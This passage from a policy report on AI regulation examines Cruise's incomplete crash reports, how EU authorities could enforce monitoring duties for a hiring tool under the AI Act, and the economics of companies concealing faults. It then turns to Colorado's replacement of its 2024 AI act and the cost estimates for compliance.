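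Cruise sent NHTSA the full 45-second video at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later, it filed the written report that the order then required within one day. The order called for details from before, during and after the crash, but the report did not mention that the car had dragged the woman forward. The paralegal who drafted it said he had not known about the dragging. In the next report, due after ten days, Cruise stated that there were no updates. Of the three reports, only the 30-day one, which Cruise filed on 3 November after GM had pressed for a fuller account, mentioned the dragging.

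By then the regulators knew about the dragging. NHTSA had seen it in the video, and on 16 October it opened an investigation into this crash and three other incidents, two of which had come to light only through social media. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had watched the video without interruption on 3 October, noticed that the car moved again, and had Cruise replay the video several times.

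The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Within days the company stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It later cut 24% of its workforce.

The fines came later and did Cruise less damage. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, little more than 1% of the maximum in the current order. It also had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter (TTNews, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). According to the settlement, Cruise had found and corrected four earlier crash reports with missing details. In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

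Accounts of Cruise's motives differ. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence the federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission deserves more weight because Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed the regulators, and Smith (2024) notes that its clients were Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, observes that the outside investigations made no recommendations on safety engineering, so they did not settle how to prevent a similar crash.

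NHTSA would have taken a month to learn what happened if it had relied on the written reports alone. It found out sooner because it had asked for the video the day after the crash. The fixed schedule of updates made little difference because Cruise's second report repeated the first.

### What hiring and credit lack

Few of the circumstances that exposed Cruise exist when a program ranks applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who receives a public benefit.

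| Condition | Medical devices | Automated cars | AI in hiring, credit and public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Often, but not when errors only show up across many patients | Usually | Seldom: an unfair refusal looks like a fair one |
| Evidence that outsiders hold | Hospital records | Police reports, witnesses and video | Usually only the refusal itself |
| A manageable number of known companies | Makers with FDA authorisation | 106 named companies | No list of the employers that New York's law covers; providers in the EU must register from December 2027 |
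| An identifiable product | Named device and manufacturer | Vehicle identification number | A tool that each customer may configure differently |
| A regulator that can stop its use | Yes, the FDA | Yes: permits in California, recalls nationwide | In the EU from December 2027; New York's hiring law provides for fines |

The lack of visible harm is the most serious of these differences. NHTSA can require a report on every crash that puts someone in hospital, and the company doesn't have to decide first whether its software was to blame. A similar rule for a hiring tool would require a report on every rejection, which would give the regulator too many cases to review and still not reveal which ones were unfair. Before reporting unfair treatment, the provider would have to compare outcomes across groups, which may take thousands of applicants.

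Mistakes are somewhat easier to find in credit than in hiring. Supervisors can already inspect banks' records, and a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay, though not whether the people it refused would have. An office that screens benefit claims may discover wrong refusals through appeals, but only from people who have the time and knowledge to appeal. If it reported only successful appeals, its figures would have the same weakness as MAUDE's, because they would depend on who complained.

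The number of companies matters because a regulator has to read the reports and notice which companies send none. NHTSA has named 106 companies, so it knows whose reports to expect. New York's agency would have to check every employer with an office job in the city. A duty on the makers of hiring tools would be easier to supervise than one on employers, if the makers receive the employers' figures.

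Identifying the product involved is partly a matter of record-keeping. A carmaker can tell which vehicles need a correction, but New York's published audits often left out the version of the hiring tool. Legislators could require a version number in every report at little cost. That would not be enough on its own, because two employers using the same version may apply different selection criteria and get different results.

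The power to stop a product is easier to create by law, but using it can disrupt services people rely on. When California suspended Cruise's permits, people could take another taxi. An employer that loses its ranking tool can return to reading applications by hand. But a benefits office that has dismissed the staff who assessed claims may be unable to switch off its system without delaying payments, so a regulator might hesitate to order this even with strong evidence.

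Two ideas from the older systems could still be useful. Under a definition of notice as broad as NHTSA's, the provider of a hiring tool could have to report every lawsuit or news investigation that alleges discrimination, without first deciding whether the allegation is true. A quarterly report like the one Babic and colleagues propose for medical AI could give selection rates for each group even when nobody has complained. A regulator would still need a way to check the figures. NHTSA could compare Cruise's account with 45 seconds of video, but to check a hiring tool, a regulator would need the original applications, the rankings and the recruiters' decisions, most of which only the provider and its customers have.

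## Can a regulator find and prove a breach?

A regulator can prove fairly easily that a provider has no monitoring plan, or that it wrote one and ignored it. Proving that a provider monitored too little is harder. If nobody has compared how a tool treats different groups, the regulator may never hear of a problem. No authority has tried to prove a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027, so for now one can only study the procedure as written.

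### From a complaint to an order

Suppose that in March 2029 a woman returning from parental leave applies for a warehouse job at the supermarket chain, and the chain rejects her within minutes. The software firm first sold the hiring tool in 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not cover it.

Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The woman has only the rejection, the chain's notice that it uses a high-risk system, and perhaps an explanation of the decision. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the article does not require it to open a case or send her a decision. Organisations can complain too, and a trade union that filed thirty similar rejections together would give the authority a much stronger reason to investigate.

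| Step | Evidence the authority needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to look | Signs of a pattern, such as several complaints, a company's own report or a leaked document | Applicants, staff, journalists, the provider, employers |
| Requesting documents and logs | The monitoring plan, its results, the risk file and the logs for the period | The provider; employers for their own logs and hiring results |
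| Testing | The version in use in March, test CVs and information on the language model | The provider and the model's supplier |
| Finding a risk | Reason to think the tool harms people, and a requirement that it fails | The authority, if the earlier steps worked |
| Ordering a correction | Proof that the repaired tool treats applicants properly | The provider and employers |
| Imposing a fine | A breach that carries a fine, how long it lasted, and who knew | The provider's internal records |

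The authority begins by sending the provider a reasoned request. According to the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider must then supply the documents that demonstrate conformity and any logs under its control. It must keep the technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it has to keep the logs for only six months. If the woman complains in July and the authority writes to the firm in October, the authority will get the plan for regular checks but may not get the record of how the tool ranked her.

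Authorities also have full access to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test the system. These show what the provider could have known before release, but they don't contain the employers' later decisions, which the authority has to request from each employer. Employers must cooperate, but if several hundred of them use the tool, the authority will probably ask only a sample.

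The authority could test the tool by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a gap for parental leave. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests have been inconclusive. The authority can learn more about how the tool treats applicants from its rankings than from its code, so this restriction matters less than the possibility that the firm has changed the tool since March. If it has, a test in October examines the wrong version. If the firm cannot or will not supply information about another company's language model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

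Under Article 79, once the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the whole Act. If it finds a breach, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. If the firm does too little, the authority can provisionally ban the tool from the national market. The ban counts as justified if neither another country's authority nor the European Commission objects within three months. If either objects, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified within six months of being notified of the ban.

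Under Article 82, if a tool complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights, the authority can require measures to remove the danger. This may be the Act's most useful power against discrimination. An authority could show that the tool ranks parents too low and order a change without proving that the provider's monitoring was disproportionately weak. It could not fine the provider, though, because there would be no breach.

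Missing paperwork is even easier to prove. If the provider has not registered the system or has no technical documentation, the authority can order the provider to fix this without finding any risk. An authority with few staff may be tempted to concentrate on these quick cases and neglect the unfair rankings.

To prove that a provider failed to report an incident, a regulator must also show when the provider became aware of it. Only a provider that monitors its tool is likely to have a record of that date.

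### Which breaches carry a fine?

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a list of breaches. The list omits Article 72 on monitoring and Article 73 on serious incidents, as well as Article 27. But it includes the provider's general duties under Article 16, one of which is to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. That system must include "the setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of monitoring in accordance with Article 72. A provider that never monitors its tool therefore also breaches Article 16, and a national authority can fine it for that.

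This route is less certain for a single unreported incident, because Article 17 requires only reporting procedures. A firm could have an excellent written procedure and still fail to report one incident. The authority could argue that the quality system has to ensure compliance with the Act, and that a procedure nobody follows doesn't do that. The argument is sensible, but courts tend to read penalty rules narrowly, and none has ruled on this point.

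Member states set their own penalties for breaches outside the list, so a firm that fails to report an incident could be fined millions of euros in one country and a few thousand in another for the same failure.

Since July 2026 the AI Office has been solely responsible for certain AI systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. It does not have this difficulty, because it can impose fines on these systems' operators for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". Two hiring tools with the same fault can therefore face different rules on fines, depending on whether the AI Office is responsible for them.

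| Breach | Fine from a national authority | Fine from the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring at all | Up to €15 million or 3%, through Articles 16 and 17 | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| One unreported serious incident | Disputable under Articles 16 and 17; otherwise national law | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment | National law | Up to €15 million or 3%, if the deployer is also the provider or part of its group |
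| An incorrect or misleading answer to a request | Up to €7.5 million or 1% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |

The fine for misleading answers also has a gap, because it covers only information that a company supplies "in reply to a request". Cruise left the worst part of its robotaxi crash out of a report that it filed under a standing duty to report, not in reply to a request. A report under Article 73 would arguably not be a reply to a request either, so an authority would have to treat a similar omission as a failure to report or rely on national law.

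All these figures are maximums. When setting a fine, the authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what the company gained, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported the breach itself. The Act doesn't specify how much a voluntary report should reduce the fine.

### The authorities in 2026

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service.

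The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine member states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves outside certifiers. Twelve had made a partial start, including Germany and France, which still had only draft laws. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

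Later sources give more detail but disagree about which authorities exist. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries in September. The map places Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the countries with one central authority, so it probably includes bodies that governments had announced but not yet appointed. A commentary by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, gives a much higher number, presumably because it counts regional and local product safety offices. Denmark's position is also unclear. The Future of Life Institute lists three Danish authorities under a law in force since August 2025, but a year later a newspaper article, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), reported that the country had no national supervisor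 and no route for complaints. The 2025 law may not have covered the rules that took effect in August 2026.

All 27 member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system if documents do not show whether it has infringed people's rights. However, under the amended Article 77, they obtain companies' documents through the market surveillance authority, which also organises the test. In a country without such an authority, an equality body has the legal right to make these requests but nobody to send them to.

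About two-thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz mapped divide enforcement among existing regulators. Ireland has split the task among 15 bodies, while Cyprus has given all of it to its communications commissioner. Existing regulators know their industries, and a financial supervisor already has access to a bank's records. But each body needs people who can test a model, or a way to share them with other bodies.

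The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, member states must report to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. A small authority can call on experts from the EU's scientific panel, possibly for a fee, and get advice from the testing centres that the Commission must designate.

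A tool sold in ten countries may also involve ten authorities. Marcelin contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, which requires data protection authorities to cooperate through a "one-stop shop" in cross-border cases, and reports that researchers expect uneven enforcement of the AI Act. Authorities can propose joint investigations, but these are meant for categories of systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, so someone has to discover the risk first.

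### The AI Office's larger role

Before July 2026, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus made the Office the only supervisor of these systems and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. This rule would cover AI hiring features on LinkedIn, which the EU designated as a very large platform in 2023. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts and financial services.

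The Office can inspect premises, demand explanations, appoint outside auditors and order a company to preserve data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies. It has five years from the end of a breach to act.

The new division can split a single complaint between two regulators. If the supermarket chain buys a hiring tool from the company that made the language model it runs on, the AI Office supervises the provider and a national authority supervises the chain. The national authority can ask the Office to investigate the provider, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By then most of the six months of logs may be gone, unless somebody has told the company to keep them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make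 jurisdiction even harder to determine, and that regulators who check only occasionally lack suitable tools for systems that act continuously.

The Office is also small. The unit that evaluates advanced general-purpose models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September and reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Both figures cover staff who work on general-purpose models, so they don't show how many people will supervise high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from December 2027.

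The Office's first actions also concerned models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information on safety, security and copyright. The requests show that the Commission is willing to use new powers within a month of getting them, but they do not test whether it can prove that a company failed to monitor a product.

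### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of 480 public AI incidents. Companies' own monitoring had detected 5% of the incidents. Of these, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. The researchers conclude that internal monitoring is probably the most effective measure available.

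The 77.1% is not a rate of lawbreaking, because the AI Act's high-risk duties did not apply to any of the incidents when they happened. The incidents date from 2020 to 2026 and come from many countries, and many of the systems would not be high-risk anyway.

The figure isn't a reliable rate of missing monitoring either. The researchers used a program to search reports of each incident for certain keywords. A journalist who writes about a chatbot's bad advice seldom mentions the company's quarterly accuracy review, so a company that monitors well can look the same as one that does nothing. The researchers acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect what reporters left out, and they list a comparison with experts' judgments as future work.

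More seriously, the gap between 87.5% and 5.3% partly follows from the study's scoring rule. According to the study's table of methods, the program judged compliance with Article 72 by "Detection method + monitoring keywords", so a company that detected its own incident earned credit for monitoring because it had detected the incident. The percentages correspond to 21 of 24 incidents detected internally and about 24 of 456 detected by others. A statistical test shows that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference produced by the scoring rule would pass the same test.

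Mumtaz and colleagues mention two other weaknesses: few incidents were detected internally, and companies with good monitoring are probably better run in general. They still use the 24 incidents to project that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85%. That projection has the same problems and deserves no weight.

Some of the study's findings are still useful to a regulator. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of the incidents, but mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. In 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, the public record did not show whether the organisation had complied. An authority with the power to demand the documents could settle that question, which researchers cannot do from press reports.

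### When does it pay to keep quiet?

A provider that cares only about money will look for faults and report them when this costs less than the penalty it can expect for silence:

M + R + L < q × (F + R + D)

On the left, M is the cost of monitoring, R is the cost of repairing the tool, and L is the business the provider loses by admitting the fault. On the right, q is the chance that somebody else exposes the fault, F is the fine, and D is the business the provider loses after that exposure. R appears on both sides because the provider also has to repair the tool if somebody else exposes the fault.

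Suppose the software firm has a turnover of €40 million and fewer than 250 employees. As a medium-sized company, it faces the lower of the two limits on fines, so its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. Reporting costs the firm €600,000 in total, made up of €100,000 for monitoring, €200,000 for the repair and €300,000 for the admission. If the firm keeps quiet and somebody exposes it, it pays €2 million in total, made up of the fine, the repair and €600,000 in lost business. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above 30% (€600,000 ÷ €2 million).

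The table compares this firm with a company fifty times its size whose other costs are ten times as high. All the costs are invented, but the fines follow Article 99.

| | Software firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €40 million | €2 billion |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 million | €60 million |
| Cost of finding, repairing and reporting the fault | €0.6 million | €6 million |
| Cost of exposure with the maximum fine | €2 million | €68 million |
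| Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper | 30% | 9% |
| The same, if the fine is a tenth of the maximum | 65% | 43% |

If the true chance of exposure is 10%, the large company narrowly benefits from reporting, provided it expects the maximum fine, but the software firm does not. If the fine were the only change, lawmakers would have to raise the software firm's maximum from €1.2 million to €5.2 million to make reporting worthwhile. A fine that large might bankrupt the firm, so raising the chance of exposure is the better option.

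The incentive is even weaker before the firm has looked for a fault. Monitoring costs €100,000 whether or not the tool has a fault, while the other €500,000 arises only if it does. If one tool in five has a serious fault, looking and reporting costs €200,000 on average, and silence costs €400,000 multiplied by the chance of exposure. Looking and reporting is therefore cheaper only if that chance exceeds 50%. If the authority halves the fine because the firm was negligent rather than dishonest, the threshold rises to 71%. Punishing concealment more than ignorance is fair in one sense, but it also gives firms a reason not to monitor their tools.

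Real managers have motives besides avoiding a fine, including conscience and fear of a scandal. Lost business can also hurt a company far more than the fine. The suspension of Cruise's permits, for example, hurt it more than its penalties did. But employers will not leave a provider over a fault they never hear about, or one that hurts only the applicants they rejected.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model that includes the customer. In the model, a vendor decides how open to make its system to checks and how much to spend on preventing harm. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Customers who cannot easily switch vendors gain little from discovering a fault, so they monitor less and regulators have less evidence. The vendor responds by making its system exactly as open as the rules require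 and spending too little on prevention, which the paper calls "proxy compliance".

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 37% when customers are locked in and there are no independent audits, to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when there are also independent audits. They set most of the other values to 1 for simplicity, so the example shows the direction of the effects but not their size. The model also assumes that an audit produces usable evidence, which is doubtful for a hiring tool when the employers using it have deleted the records.

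### What would raise the chance of exposure?

Keeping logs longer is the cheapest improvement. An employer with 1,500 applicants a year needs two years to collect the 3,000 that a reliable comparison may require, but it is allowed to delete each log after six months. Lawmakers could require providers and employers to keep a short coded record of each application for three years, with the score, the version of the tool and the outcome. This would increase the privacy risk, because records kept longer are exposed to theft or misuse for longer. National authorities should also get the express power, which the AI Office already has, to order a company to preserve data, so that they can stop the deletion with their first letter.

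Access for outside auditors would help more, at least in theory. In Burnat and Davidson's model, strong enough audit rights work no matter how much customers depend on the vendor. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from very large platforms, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right to examine a hiring tool. Technical restrictions can undermine even a good access right. Burnat and Davidson point to large social media platforms where such restrictions block the independent checks that transparency rules depend on. For hiring tools, auditors would need employers' outcome data as well as the provider's model, and someone would have to reconcile that access with Article 4a's ban on sharing data about ethnic origin.

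Whistleblowers can expose what a company already knows. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids retaliation, and an employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At a small software firm, perhaps five people see the monthly figures, so managers could easily guess who leaked them. If the firm never compared results for men and women, its employees would have no evidence of a disparity to report.

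Employers that report a risk must also suspend the tool, so they need some relief too. Authorities could allow a short transition in which recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications while the provider investigates.

A provider should know in advance what it will gain by reporting itself. In the example, the software firm pays no fine if it comes forward. Each €100,000 that an authority fines a firm that comes forward would raise the chance of exposure needed to make reporting worthwhile by five percentage points. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, and this works because each member fears that another will confess first. A hiring tool usually has only one provider, so that pressure is absent, and a promise of leniency will achieve little unless the provider also expects somebody to check.

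Random inspections create that expectation without relying on complaints. EU authorities can start investigations on their own initiative, and from December 2027 they will be able to pick systems to inspect from the EU's register of high-risk systems. New York's agency never had such a list. The AI Act does not set a minimum number of inspections.

Suppose outsiders expose 10% of faults, faults last three years, and an inspection finds an existing fault 80% of the time. To raise the chance that a fault is exposed to the software firm's 30%, an authority would have to inspect about a tenth of providers each year. With 500 providers, that means 50 inspections a year. If each takes 20 working days, about five full-time inspectors could do them. Even if the true workload were four times as high, a large country could staff it, though a small one perhaps could not. Besides reading the plan, inspectors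 would need to make further checks, such as comparing it with the dated results, asking employers for a sample of raw records, and running their own test CVs.

Inspections should also cover providers that have decided their Annex III systems are not high-risk. Article 80 lets authorities use the register to check these decisions, but this check will miss providers that register nothing.

A reversed burden of proof would make the provider show that it had monitored properly. The Act already partly does this, because the provider must produce the documents that demonstrate conformity. A general presumption of guilt would go too far, since fines of this size resemble criminal penalties and European courts protect defendants who face them. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. If a provider cannot produce a result that its own plan called for, the authority may assume that the provider did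 not do the check. To stop providers from responding by putting less in their plans, the rule would need a short list of results that every plan must include. The Omnibus has just abolished the binding template that could have contained this list.

EU equality law already requires an employer to prove that it did not discriminate once a claimant presents facts that suggest it did. Rejected applicants rarely have such facts. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a court could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything. An authority's finding that a tool ranks women too low would be much stronger evidence, and thousands of applicants could rely on it if the authority published it. The AI Office has to publish its decisions on breaches, but the AI Act does not expressly require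 national authorities to publish theirs.

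## Should the law require continuing assessment at all?

Inspections and longer record-keeping are worth paying for only if the duties they help enforce are sound. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature dropped its requirement for yearly assessments before it had applied to anyone. That summer, the EU kept its monitoring duties but postponed them and gave up the power to impose a monitoring template.

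### What Colorado removed

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required employers, banks and landlords that used AI as a substantial factor in important decisions to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and how the deployer monitored the system in use. Deployers also had to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination.

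The yearly review was potentially a stronger duty than the impact assessment, because it covered what the system had done and not only what might go wrong. The act set no method for the review, but an employer could hardly have reviewed a hiring tool without comparing selection rates. The impact assessment had to list only "any metrics" the deployer used, so an employer that measured nothing could have left that part blank.

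The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the whole act. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

| Duty of the deployer | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Removed |
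| Review for actual discrimination | Yearly | Removed |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days of discovering it | Removed |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

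Colorado's 2024 act already offered human review, although *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes it as new. The 2026 act defines it more strictly. The reviewer must be trained, must have authority to override the decision and may not simply default to the system's output.

The new law also has two useful provisions that the AI Act lacks. Developers (Colorado's term for providers) must tell deployers about any update likely to affect the system's results. A rejected applicant can ask for the name and version of the tool.

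### Who wanted the change, and who objected

Businesses opposed the 2024 act from the start. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reports that technology firms, venture capitalists and business leaders feared it would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed it but criticised its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Polis, the bill's sponsor and the attorney general then promised to revise it.

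Three attempts to do so failed in 2025, and the legislature only delayed the start from February to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of technology companies, business groups, trade unions and consumer advocates. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended the group, that the group's meetings were not fully public, and that the final bill was almost identical to the draft the group released in March 2026.

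President Trump criticised the 2024 act in an executive order in December 2025. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The state attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, and the legislature replaced the act before the court did so. The working group had released its draft before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt the rewrite, though it may have made lawmakers less willing to defend the old act.

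The new bill passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told a committee that the technology industry had spent "massive amounts of money" on the issue and that the new bill contained "no testing, no requirements". He was more conciliatory at the signing, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him calling his first law "pretty aggressive".

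The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, objected most clearly to losing the discrimination analyses. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* quotes the federation's director as saying that the bill "may be the best we can do right now". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, also criticises the loss of the safety and testing requirements. But the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado supported the compromise, as did the Chamber of Commerce.

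Colorado's experience is evidence about politics, but it does not show whether yearly assessments work. The duty to carry them out never took effect, so nobody can compare employers that assessed their tools with employers that did not.

### The quarrel over the EU's delay

The European Commission defended the Digital Omnibus mainly on practical grounds. It said the delay was needed because standards and authorities were late, and that a voluntary template would allow flexibility. In July 2025, before the Commission made its proposal, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. In November more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions condemned the wider package, which also affected data protection law, as a historic rollback of digital rights.

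The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a position in between. In a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026, they supported reducing the administrative burden but warned that a delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly (summarised in Pingen, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). They asked the Parliament and the Council to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

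According to the National Law Review, they also wanted providers to keep registering systems the providers had classified as not high-risk, and wanted sensitive data to be used to counter bias only where strictly necessary. The final law contains both safeguards. Most of the Act's general transparency rules started on time, but the high-risk rules did not.

The Commission's argument is much stronger for conformity assessment than for monitoring. A provider that has to certify its system against a long list of requirements needs to know what they mean in technical terms, but it can count how many men and women its tool shortlists without a European standard. The EU could have started with a small duty to collect such figures and postponed the rest. The standards bodies would then have had real data when they wrote thresholds.

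Making the template voluntary is also an odd concession to companies that complain about vague rules. A binding template would have restricted large providers that have their own monitoring systems, but it would have made clear to small software firms what they had to write. The EU could instead have required authorities to accept any plan that followed the template, while leaving providers free to design their own.

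### What a legal duty could achieve

The main argument for requiring continuing assessment is that only the organisations that build and run a system have the information needed to judge it. Opponents can reply that an employer using a hiring system often has too few applicants to detect a problem. This is a good objection to Colorado's 2024 act, which required each deployer to carry out a yearly review, but a weaker one to a duty on the provider, which can pool its customers' results.

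Supporters also argue that lawsuits come too late. In the warehouse example, employers shortlisted 160 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men in one quarter. If the applicants were equally suitable, about 40 women lost a place on the shortlist. A provider that noticed and corrected the gap after one quarter could limit the harm to those 40 women. The number might reach 160 by the time of a yearly review, and 480 by the end of a three-year lawsuit. A court could compensate some of the women, but only if they knew they had a claim.

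Monitoring also starts after the harm, so it does not help the first 40 women. Its advantage over a lawsuit depends entirely on how soon somebody measures the gap and acts on it. An assessment that consists only of a signed description would not have this advantage.

The third argument is that few companies monitor voluntarily, even in medicine. They may have decided that the benefit is too small, but without counting most of the harm to patients or applicants. That is a standard reason for regulation. However, a legal duty does not necessarily produce monitoring, as in New York, where few audits have been published.

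### What it would cost

The best-known estimates for the EU come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the proposed AI Act, which put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, depending on the use.

Both critics and defenders of the Act can cite the study behind these figures, led by the think tank CEPS, because it also estimated much higher costs for companies without a quality management system. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. A large manufacturer usually has such a system already, but a start-up with one hiring tool may not.

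In Colorado, the cost estimates depended on how broadly the 2024 act was read. The state's Judicial Department asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time posts for the first year, mostly for its probation service. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) explains that the department assumed the act covered any work done within an electronic system and not by a human. The department also expected more appeals. The legislature's analysts read the act more narrowly and budgeted nothing.

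A year later the department asked for seven posts because its case-management system gives people on probation a risk score. The legislature's budget committee granted half a post, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). At the department's average cost of about $89,000 per post, seven posts would cost about $620,000 and half a post about $44,000.

| Estimate | Amount | Main assumption |
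|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021: requirements for one system | €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking | An average system worth €170,000 |
| European Commission, 2021: human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | The use calls for human oversight |
| CEPS study, 2021: quality management | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | The company has no such system |
| Colorado Judicial Department, 2024 | $673,957 and 7.6 posts in the first year | The act covers nearly all computerised work |
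| Colorado budget committee, 2025 | Half a post | The act covers the probation service's case-management system |

None of these figures isolates the cost of monitoring a system after release. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what complying with its new law will cost. The complaint is fair, though the Chamber's comments on this point give no estimate either.

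The cost to small deployers is a real problem because assessing a system takes much the same work whether an employer has 60 staff or 60,000. The 2024 act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as intended and passed on any comparable assessment from the developer. This helped small firms, but a rejected applicant loses just as much when the employer is small.

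Sharing the work would save more. If 300 employers used the same hiring tool and each spent 40 hours a year on an assessment, at €50 an hour, they would together spend €600,000, largely on describing the same software. If the provider instead spent 400 hours on one thorough analysis, and each employer spent four hours supplying figures and checking its own results, the total would be €80,000. These numbers are invented, but the saving does not depend much on the exact hours, because it comes from not writing the same document 300 times.

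### Duties too vague to obey

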